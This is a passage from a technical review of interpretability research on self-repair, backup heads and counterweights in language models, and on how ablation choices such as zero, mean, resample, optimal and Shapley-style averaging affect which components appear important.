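In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Compensation matched the damage most closely for ablations at layer 23 of 32, where the lost direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation. Almost all of that compensation came from the MLPs rather than other attention heads.

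McGrath and colleagues used two toy models to separate these responses. Let $u$ be the input, let $x=u$ be the output of an early component, and let a later component add $f$, so that the result is $y=x+f$. The later component could follow either of these rules:

$$\text{erasure: } f=-x,\qquad\qquad \text{self-repair: } f=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x=u\\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Setting $x$ to zero has no effect on $y$ under either erasure or self-repair. Under erasure, $y$ is already zero because the later component cancels $x$. Under self-repair, $y$ stays equal to $u$ because the later component takes over when $x$ is ablated.

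In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) moved from studying whole layers on factual prompts to studying individual heads on ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect when the head is removed. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it was larger than the head's original effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's score.

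Some of this repair requires no response from any head or MLP, because layer normalisation enlarges what remains when the stream shrinks, as noted for GIM. With $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ as the scale before and after ablation, a head with no later components to influence changes the correct token's score by

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\text{score}+\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

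If the score is 15 and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02, the first term alone adds 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough. Zero ablation is especially likely to produce this effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank the residual stream on every token they examined, while replacing the head's output with outputs from other text did so on 91 percent of tokens.

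They also traced part of the repair to a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less when the head is removed. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10 percent of that head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that backup heads exist because many layers can carry out the same step, and the earliest one to detect that the step is needed usually does it. If an ablation prevents that, a later head detects that the step is still needed and carries it out. The backup name movers do move names on some other text, and they start doing so on the Mary and John task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

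### Measuring a head after others are gone

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues introduced in July 2026, searches for backups directly. It needs a set $S$ of primary components, which the researcher supplies. Let $z_M$ be the model's output scores for all tokens when the components in $M$ are ablated. The method measures the effect of each candidate $u$ with the primary set present and again with it removed:

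$$e_u=z_{\varnothing}-z_{\{u\}},\qquad e_{u\mid S}=z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}.$$

It then ranks candidates by how much the size of the effect grows:

$$\text{growth}_u=\mathcal{E}(e_{u\mid S})-\mathcal{E}(e_u),\qquad \mathcal{E}(v)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the intact model gives token $i$, and $\bar v=\sum_i p_iv_i$. So $\mathcal{E}$ is the probability-weighted variance of the score changes, averaged over prompts. Raising every score by the same amount adds nothing to $\mathcal{E}$ and doesn't change the model's probabilities. A head that matters equally in both states has zero growth, however important it is.

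Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to scores computed for one component at a time in the intact model. Their construction is the OR function from earlier in another form. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone, let $b$ be the activation of a backup, normally 1, and let the output be

$$q+(1-q)\,b.$$

In the intact model, the backup has a zero gradient and no ablation effect. The same is true of an irrelevant component that has the same activation but is not read by any later layer. Any score based only on activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model therefore ranks them equally. Once the primary set is removed, ablating the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

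Under the proposition, the intact model can still contain traces of a backup. The interaction appears in the second derivative, as in the OR example. Relationships between heads are also informative in GPT-2 small, where ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers recovers the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation does.

### Interactions of all orders

The change in a candidate's effect includes more than its pairwise interactions with the primary components. For a set $T$ of components, define the interaction as the part of the joint effect that no smaller subset accounts for:

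$$I_T=\sum_{A\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|A|}\,(z_\varnothing-z_A).$$

The effect of ablating any set is then the sum of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets. Since $e_{u\mid S}$ is the effect of ablating $S\cup\{u\}$ minus the effect of ablating $S$, every term without $u$ cancels. What remains is

$$e_{u\mid S}-e_u=\sum_{s\in S} I_{\{u,s\}}+\sum_{\{s,s'\}\subseteq S} I_{\{u,s,s'\}}+\cdots$$

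With three primary heads, the right side has seven terms. Measuring the candidate with all three removed gives their sum without measuring each one.

A three-way OR shows why higher-order interactions can matter. Suppose any one of A, B and C is enough to produce a behaviour. Removing one or two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero, and the redundancy shows up only when all three are removed. If A and B are the primary set, C's effect rises from 0 to 1 once both are gone. In the indirect-object circuit, however, pairwise interactions account for most of the signal. A version limited to pairs recovered the backups nearly as well, though it took 567 forward passes per prompt instead of 283.

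Ranking by growth also misses some compensation, because it finds only components whose effects become larger. A suppressor that compensates by becoming less active has negative growth. A head that pushes the scores one way in the intact model and equally far the other way after the removal has zero growth, even though its effect has reversed.

### Recovering the eight backups

Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores separate the eight known backup heads from the other 133 candidates. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking gives 0.5.

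| Score | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.581 | – | – |

Conditional co-ablation is the top right entry, but gradient scores do almost as well when researchers compute them in both states and take the difference. As in the OR example, a gradient can be accurate for each state, so most of the failure in the intact model comes from measuring the wrong state rather than from using gradients.

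The gradient version also takes far less compute. Attribution patching in both states takes two forward and two backward passes per prompt, or about six forward passes' worth of compute, compared with 284 for conditional co-ablation on the same candidates. However, the gradient version requires a metric for the task, such as the margin between the names, while conditional co-ablation uses the full set of output scores.

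The ranking with an AUC of 0.941 still had errors near the top. Four of the eight backups were in the top eight and six were in the top 20. The reference labels also come from an experiment that removed the name movers, which favours methods that do the same. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to build another reference set, made up of heads that attend to the correct name and copy it but contribute little. Their method scored 0.983 on this set and single ablation scored 0.444. Single ablation was bound to score poorly, because the heads were chosen partly for contributing little.

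The result depends heavily on the choice of primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for those most like the name movers in depth, the damage they caused and how far they shifted the output. Conditioning on the 16 closest matches gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so a similar amount of disruption isn't enough to reveal the backups. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either, since freezing its scale raised the AUC to 0.983.

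The test described earlier removes the name movers and then holds selected heads at their intact-model outputs. Holding the eight documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. This is only about half of the 1.11 they had added directly, so other parts of the model probably compensated in turn. Holding the method's own top eight heads lowered the margin by 0.90, and holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average. But holding the top eight heads from GradDrop in the intact model lowered it by 1.36, even though none of them is a documented backup. The test therefore shows that the selected heads matter after the removal, but it can't confirm that they are the backups.

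### Other models and the choice of primary set

Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In twelve tests covering four types of head in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues compared each head's growth with the damage from holding that head fixed. The rank correlation was positive in eleven of the tests but averaged only 0.12.

They also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. They removed four induction heads together with ten heads chosen by each method, then divided the damage by the damage from choosing the ten at random. Conditional co-ablation beat random choice in every model, with an average ratio of 6.70 across model families. GradDrop, which uses only the intact model, averaged 6.86. One Qwen model accounts for much of both averages, but GradDrop's is still slightly higher without it. Choosing heads that were already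 important also raises the score on this test, so it is weak evidence of how well either method finds dormant ones.

A researcher also has to know the primary set in advance, and Gong and colleagues leave open how to find it. The set doesn't have to be complete, since a single name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out primary ones. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. For an unfamiliar behaviour, a few confidently identified heads would therefore be a better starting point than a long list from an uncertain ranking.

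### Counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) disputes the idea that ablation activates a backup at all. It argues that the components that seem to compensate, which it calls counterweights, were already opposing the signal in the intact model. Ablation weakens the signal, so their opposition weakens too.

Their main task is to judge whether a statement is true or false. They paired true and false versions of each statement and studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core, they moved its activation along a line between its values on the two statements:

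$$a(\lambda)=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\bigl(a(x')-a(x)\bigr).$$

At $\lambda=1$ the core is in its normal state, at $\lambda=0$ it favours neither verdict, and at $\lambda=-1$ it has its value from the opposite statement. At each dose $\lambda$, they measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. They did this by patching in its activation from the other statement, with the core dosed there too. Their proposed law is a straight line:

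$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

A counterweight has a negative slope $\gamma_r$, while a relay passes the signal on and has a positive slope. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line on true statements is about $-0.33-0.73\lambda$. Its contribution to the correct verdict is therefore about $-1.06$ in the normal model ($\lambda=1$), $-0.33$ when the core is neutral ($\lambda=0$), and $0.40$ when the core is fully swapped ($\lambda=-1$). An ordinary ablation would show only that the contribution rises, which might be mistaken for a backup switching on.

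Of the 81 units the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues had selected units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays doesn't represent these models as a whole. Slopes were larger for units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response.

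They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at ½ and −½, where the lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. However, the test doses lie between the fitted ones, and joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the lines' squared error, in units of the measurement error. The response is smooth and roughly linear, but the test doesn't establish that it follows a single straight line, and it levels off beyond a full swap. Each point also averages hundreds of statement pairs, so a unit that switched on at a different dose for each pair could produce the same kind of smooth average.

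Neighbouring layers often oppose each other even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This pattern was missing early in training and developed later. The paper did not find it in the other two families, one of which was GPT-2.

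### Backups or counterweights?

Both accounts cover the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, where Ahmad and colleagues applied their method. They used two of the name movers as the core and swapped the names to create the contrast. Seven of the ten later heads they examined followed the linear law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.89, for head 7 of layer 10, a negative name mover already known to suppress names that earlier heads favour. The next steepest was −0.13, for a backup name mover. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a coupling that was already active.

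A head with a negative slope can still support the answer, because its contribution in the normal model is $\text{own}_r+\gamma_r$. For example, a head with $\text{own}_r=0.2$ and $\gamma_r=-0.1$ supports the answer by 0.1 in the normal model and by 0.2 when the core is neutral. It fits the law and counts as a counterweight, but it behaves like a partly active backup. The documented backups look more like this example than like suppressors. In the normal model, their direct contributions add up to +0.57, and ablating all eight lowers the margin.

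Gong and colleagues' data match the shape of response that the dose account predicts. When they scaled down the name movers in four equal steps, the average extra damage from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increase was nearly linear, with no sign of a threshold, so calling these heads "dormant" is misleading if it suggests that they switch on.

The interventions also differ in a way that could hide real backups. Swapping the names changes which name the core promotes, but the core still writes a name, whereas zero ablation leaves it writing nothing. If a backup responds to the absence of that step, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, the swap may not trigger it. Not every ablation of a head corresponds to a dose, because a head's output is a vector, and the zero vector will generally lie off the line through its outputs on two prompts. This problem doesn't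 arise for a neuron, whose activation is a single number, so any replacement value falls on the line.

A fair comparison would apply both interventions to the same heads and report each head's starting contribution and slope for individual prompts. As the name movers weaken, a pure suppressor's contribution should rise from below zero towards zero, while a backup's should start near or above zero and keep rising. Holding suppressors and backups fixed, separately and together, would show how much of the margin depends on each.

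Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran part of this comparison on Pythia models in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They hid the output of the name-retrieving heads from selected later heads but left it available to the rest of the model. Suppressors opposed the answer less, much as the counterweight account predicts. Backup heads barely responded, although they did respond when the retrieving heads were fully ablated. So the backups seem to react to wider changes in the model, not directly to the missing signal, and both accounts may be right for different heads.

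### Compensation in larger models

Gupta and colleagues also measured how compensation changes with model size, using six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They ablated enough of the retrieving heads to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 from the margin between the names. They split the compensation into weaker suppression, changes in other heads, changes in MLPs, and normalisation. Harm is the fall in the margin that remained after compensation, so a negative value means the margin rose.

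| Model size | Contribution lost | Restored by weaker suppression | Restored by other heads | Harm | Harm with backups held fixed | Harm with backups and suppressors held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
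| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models restored everything they had lost, and the three larger ones restored between 32 and 46 percent. Recovery falls mostly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters rather than declining steadily with model size. One reason is that larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, suppressors lowered the margin by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model.

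Backup heads still matter in the large models. Holding them fixed increased the harm at every size, by 0.30 in the 12B model, even though the net response of all the other heads there was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses partly cancel when many heads respond, but they haven't tested this. One head provided at least 90 percent of the positive response in the 1B model, while it took 34 heads in the 12B model.

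In the smallest models, backup heads and weaker suppression can also replace each other. In the ordinary ablation, the 1B model relied on one backup head, and suppression did not weaken. Holding that head fixed added only 0.10 of harm, but holding the suppressors fixed as well added another 0.94. Weaker suppression apparently provided most of the compensation when the backup head couldn't respond. The contributions in the ordinary ablation therefore don't show how much the model would lose if one form of compensation were unavailable.

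Damaging the retrieving heads in the OPT family by rounding their weights to 4 bits gave a similar result. At 125 million parameters, 41 percent of the lost contribution reached the output as harm, compared with 98 percent at 6.7 billion. All of these results come from the indirect-object task, with one trained model at each size. If the pattern holds more widely, ablating a head in a large model should measure its contribution more accurately than ablating one in GPT-2 small.

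## Which ablations can serve as the causal reference

Researchers usually judge a gradient ranking by comparing it with an ablation ranking. But the ablation ranking can also change depending on what value the experimenter substitutes for a component's output, how they measure the damage, and which other components they remove at the same time.

### What each replacement value removes

Split a component's output on prompt $x$ into its average and the part that varies from prompt to prompt, so that $c(x)=\mu+\delta(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why zero ablation, which removes both parts, and mean ablation, which removes only $\delta(x)$, measure different things. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a randomly chosen prompt $x'$, so it keeps $\mu$ but swaps $\delta(x)$ for $\delta(x')$. The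 average squared size of the change is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}&\quad \lVert\mu\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta\rVert^2\\
\text{mean:}&\quad \mathbb{E}\lVert\delta\rVert^2\\
\text{resample:}&\quad 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta\rVert^2
\end{aligned}$$

If a head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt, zero ablation can do a lot of damage while the other two do almost none.

Zero, mean and resample ablation can all put the model in a state it never reached in training. Zero ablation removes the component's mean output $\mu$, which later layers may rely on as a fixed offset. Mean ablation keeps $\mu$, but $\mu$ may not resemble any real output. For example, if a head copies "Mary" on half the prompts and "John" on the other half, its mean output writes both names at half strength. Resample ablation uses a real output from another prompt, which may conflict with what other components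 write about the current one.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of the information that the component carried, from spoofing, the harm from false information in the replacement value. Spoofing may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or leave later layers with conflicting signals. They argue that a measure of importance should capture deletion and as little spoofing as possible.

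### Optimal ablation

Their method replaces the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. Let $p(x)$ be the intact model's output probabilities, $p(x\mid c\leftarrow a)$ the probabilities after the replacement, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of the difference between them, such as KL divergence. The constant is

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(p(x\mid c\leftarrow a),\,p(x)\bigr).$$

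No replacement chosen independently of the prompt does less damage on average than the best constant, $a^*$. Such a method draws its value from a fixed distribution, so its expected damage is an average over the damage from different constants, which can't be lower than the minimum. This proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation. In practice there is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

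The comparison of methods covered every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. The causal reference was counterfactual patching, which is activation patching with activations taken from a similar prompt that has different names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median) |
|---|---|---|
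| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For a typical component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation. Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing. This follows from their definition of importance as how well the model could do without the component's information about the prompt. But a component can also matter for something it writes on every prompt. If a head always signals that a name should come next, optimal ablation can replace its output with a constant that does the same job, and the head will score as unimportant.

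Mean and optimal ablation can detect redundancy only in what varies between prompts. Suppose the two components in the OR example output 1 on every prompt. Each component's mean is 1, which is also an optimal constant for it, so ablating both by either method does no damage, while zero ablation of both eliminates the behaviour.

The replacement value also affects how close the published, hand-built circuit for the Mary and John task looks to the best possible for its size. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit that Li and Janson could find with the same number of connections did only 29 percent less damage than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits did 84 to 85 percent less damage.

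Li and Janson also used optimal ablation to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They replaced the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", with a fitted constant, restored a few attention layers at the last token, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 percent, compared with 20.2 percent when they corrupted the subject with random noise. Some of that increase is expected, because they fitted the constant to leave as little damage as possible after the restoration. The fitting does not explain why recovery was lower for groups of layers centred on 15 to 23, where it averaged 1.7 percent with the constant and 7.0 percent with noise. Optimal ablation therefore located fact recall more precisely.

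Later work has used simpler forms of optimal ablation. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants separately from the circuit to save computation. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.30 with optimal constants, 0.29 with means and 0.03 with counterfactual values. But they evaluated all the circuits with counterfactual values, which favours circuits found the same way. They also found exact optimal ablation too slow for larger models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses optimal ablation, with one constant for all token positions, to prune small transformers before translating them into readable programs.

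### How much the choice matters

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same circuits under three replacement values. One of their models is a four-layer transformer that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
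|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, 8 heads | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Greedy search, 52 connections | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Greedy search, 129 connections | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Integrated gradients, 500 connections | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.04 |

The integrated-gradients circuit has the lowest score under mean ablation and the highest under optimal ablation. The circuits are the same across the columns, and only the values that replace everything outside each circuit differ.

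A circuit can also have high average faithfulness but fail to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. With optimal constants, the hand-built circuit for the Mary and John task gave the same answer as GPT-2 on practically every prompt that GPT-2 got right, but on only 10 percent of those it got wrong. With resampled values, it matched 91 percent of the right answers and 41 percent of the wrong ones. GPT-2 rarely errs on this task, so constants fitted to its average behaviour may mostly reflect the prompts it gets right.

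The choice of ablation seems to matter less when an experimenter removes a few heads with large effects. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads selected for their importance to school maths problems lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance on those problems by 41 percent with zero ablation and 36 percent with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 percent. Ye's two ablation baselines also led to similar conclusions.

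Changing the replacement value can't make up for testing a backup head only while the heads it backs up are still working. When Gong and colleagues used single ablation to find the GPT-2 heads that back up the name movers, the AUC was 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with means, 0.69 with resampled outputs and 0.70 with random noise of matching mean and spread. Conditional co-ablation, which also tests each head after the name movers are removed, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements.

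### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small

An ablation can also remove the wrong thing. In October 2026, Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, described an error found in existing code for ablating single heads. Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins these into a vector of 768 and multiplies it by the output matrix, so with $h_k$ as head $k$'s numbers and $W_O^{(k)}$ as its rows of the matrix, the block's output is

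$$[h_1,\dots,h_{12}]\,W_O=\sum_{k=1}^{12}h_k W_O^{(k)}.$$

This output also has 768 numbers, but each one mixes contributions from all 12 heads. To remove one head, the code has to zero its 64 numbers before the multiplication. Zeroing the third group of 64 in the output would remove part of every head's contribution rather than ablate head 3.

Huang compared the faulty and correct versions on a copying task, in which GPT-2 small sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057 across the model's 144 heads, and their top five heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap. A researcher who tested a gradient score against the faulty version could easily conclude that the score was useless.

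The metric can also make harmful ablations look harmless. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy further (a floor effect). On the copying task it was 99.5 percent accurate, and at that level accuracy can stay high even when the model's confidence falls sharply. Huang therefore measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer, which can show changes at both extremes.

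To check that the results weren't specific to one set of examples, Huang chose the five most important heads on 100 examples and measured them again on another 100. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets had a correlation of 0.974. Noise in an ablation ranking this stable could explain very little of any disagreement with a gradient ranking. But the ablation could still measure the wrong thing, since a systematic error could recur on both sets.

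Huang then compared the five heads with two kinds of control, drawing each 1,000 times. One control used any five heads, and the other replaced each chosen head with an unchosen one from the same layer.

| Heads | Average fall in log-probability on the second set |
|---|---|
| The five chosen | 0.412 |
| Random heads | 0.029 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

No control set matched the chosen heads. The layer-matched control is especially useful because four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, where removing any head might disturb all later layers. But Huang calculated the controls from single ablations instead of removing five heads jointly, so this test can't detect redundancy.

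The evidence that the heads are specific to copying is weaker. Removing them lowered the log-probability on copying by 0.139 more than on addition, a difference that 7.8 percent of random sets would match or exceed. With 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, which 27 percent of random sets would match.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed whole circuits of heads and MLP blocks from five language models, then compared the damage with that from removing random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. On most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set. But removing a circuit found for a different task did almost as much damage as removing the task's own circuit. For circuits found with integrated gradients, the average difference between the two was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Therefore, showing that removing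 a component does more damage than removing random ones is not enough to link it to a particular task.

### Size-matched nulls

Some places in a network may be sensitive to any disturbance, whatever information it removes. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (November 2026) tested this on MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combines attention with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. Mean ablation replaces a block's output $c(x)$ with its mean $\mu$, which changes the output by $\Delta=\mu-c(x)$. For each block, they also ran a control that added the same $\Delta$ with its entries shuffled. The shuffled change has the same norm and enters at the same point, but no longer matches what the block computed.

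In the smallest MambaVision model, the most damaging block removal lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, while shuffled changes at the same place lowered it by 1.29. Across all 12 blocks, the average difference between real and shuffled damage was close to zero. An ordinary ablation study would have ranked the block with the largest drop as the most important, but that drop mainly reflects a large change at a sensitive point.

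Real ablation and shuffling do have different effects in other models. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, real ablation did significantly more damage than shuffling in five of the 12 layers and significantly less in two. In the first layer, shuffling caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for real ablation. Matching the size of the change doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because later layers may be unusually sensitive to the direction of the shuffled change. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control, which flips the signs of random entries but leaves their sizes in place, and reached the same conclusions for MambaVision.

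They also removed all blocks of one type at once. For the shuffled version, they applied the same reordering to neighbouring blocks, so that changes that reinforced one another before the shuffle still did so afterwards.

| Blocks removed together | Accuracy lost (points) | Ratio to sum of single effects | Accuracy lost when shuffled | Ratio when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Mamba | 3.90 | 3.7 | 1.80 | 1.6 |
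| 6 attention | 20.58 | 7.0 | 7.81 | 2.5 |

The real removals are far more superadditive than the shuffled changes, which suggests that the blocks carry overlapping or complementary information. But the shuffled changes are superadditive too, even though they don't target what the blocks computed. For three of the four most strongly interacting pairs of blocks, they reproduced nearly all of the interaction. So part of a superadditive effect, like the roughly fourfold one in Ye's sorting models, could come from making several large disturbances at once. These figures come from a very different network, so the size of that part in Ye's models is unknown.

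### Scoring components by their effect within sets

To give redundant components some credit, researchers can average a component's effect over many different sets of removed components. Game theory offers two standard averages, the Banzhaf and Shapley values, which were designed to measure each player's power or contribution in a group. With $D(S)$ as the damage from ablating the set $S$, and $n$ components in total, they are

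$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Banzhaf:}\quad \beta_i&=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\bigl[D(S\cup\{i\})-D(S)\bigr]\\
\text{Shapley:}\quad \phi_i&=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\bigl[D(S\cup\{i\})-D(S)\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

A component's Shapley value is the average extra damage from removing it when components are removed one by one in a random order. The Banzhaf value averages the same extra damage over all sets of other components that could already have been removed, giving each set equal weight.

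In the OR example, removing A does no damage if B is present and 1 unit if B is gone. Both formulas give each case a weight of ½, so

$$\beta_A=\phi_A=\tfrac12\,(0)+\tfrac12\,(1)=\tfrac12,$$

and B gets the same. Single ablation gives both components zero. The next table adds two other functions, and a version of the Banzhaf value in which each of the other components is removed with probability ¼ instead of ½.

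| Function | Single ablation | Banzhaf | Shapley | Others removed with probability ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two | 0 | ½ | ½ | ¼ |
| AND of two | 1 | ½ | ½ | ¾ |
| OR of three | 0 | ¼ | ⅓ | 1/16 |

Shapley values always add up to the damage from removing everything, while Banzhaf values may not, as with an OR of three components. Neither value distinguishes OR from AND for two components, so a score of ½ could mean that a component has a substitute or that it needs a partner. Reporting the single-ablation effect as well distinguishes these two cases.

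Calculating either value exactly takes $2^n$ ablations. That is about a million for the 20 components in each of Ye's models, and about $2\times10^{43}$ for GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so in larger models researchers have to sample. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, did this in four video transformers with 384 heads each. In each of 3,000 trials they replaced a random 25 percent of the heads, 96 at a time, with their mean outputs, and recorded the loss of accuracy. A head's importance is the average loss over the $N_h$ trials that removed it:

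$$I(h)=\frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{n:\,h\in S_n}D(S_n).$$

$I(h)$ is closely related to the Banzhaf value. Let $\bar D$ be the average loss over all trials. If a quarter of the trials remove head $h$, the average loss with $h$ removed exceeds the average with $h$ present by $\tfrac43\,(I(h)-\bar D)$, so ranking heads by $I(h)$ gives the same order as ranking them by this difference. The Banzhaf value is the same difference when each head is removed independently with probability ½. Here, every trial removes exactly 96 heads, so keeping one head means removing another. The difference therefore measures a head's effect relative to the other heads, not on an absolute scale.

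The method takes about eight times as many runs as ablating each of the 384 heads once, and the scores are still noisy. About 750 trials remove a given head and 2,250 don't. If the loss has a standard deviation of $s$ across trials, the difference has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\tfrac1{750}+\tfrac1{2250}}\approx0.042\,s.$$

With an $s$ of 10 percentage points, the error is 0.42 points, which could be larger than the effects of many heads. Halving it takes four times as many trials. More trials don't reduce error from using a small set of test videos, since every trial uses the same videos.

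Removing many heads at once may also damage the model so much that its answers are no better than guesses. Removing another head then has no further effect, which hides differences between heads. Removing fewer heads at a time avoids this but makes larger redundant groups harder to find. If any one of $k$ components is enough for a behaviour and each is removed with probability $p$, a component's expected score is $p^{k-1}$, which is 1/64 for $p=\tfrac14$ and $k=4$.

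Even a good average over random sets doesn't identify the most damaging set of heads. In V-JEPA, one of the four video models, removing the 96 highest-ranked heads lowered action-recognition accuracy by 34.3 points, while removing the 96 heads that attended to the nearest parts of the image lowered it by 43.6. Yang and colleagues suggest that these local heads together link distant parts of a video by passing information from layer to layer. An average over random sets gives little weight to that combination.

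### How common collective dependence is

Models that answer questions about images provide some of the clearest evidence that single heads can be a poor unit for ablation. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) blocked single heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B from passing image information to the text. In 80 percent of cases, no head accounted for more than 5 percent of the effect on the answer's score.

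They then blocked many sets of heads and fitted a linear regression that predicts the answer's score from which heads are intact. If each head is blocked independently with probability ½, the regression coefficients match the Banzhaf values, apart from sampling error. In all ten models they tested, the regression explained more than 77 percent of the variance on average, so adding up the heads' separate contributions predicts most of the variation in the score. Interactions between heads therefore seem limited, although the regression was fitted to heavily damaged models and may not describe the intact one. Restoring most of the answer's score took fairly few of the heads selected by these coefficients, but removing most of it took many more, as we'd expect if some heads are redundant.

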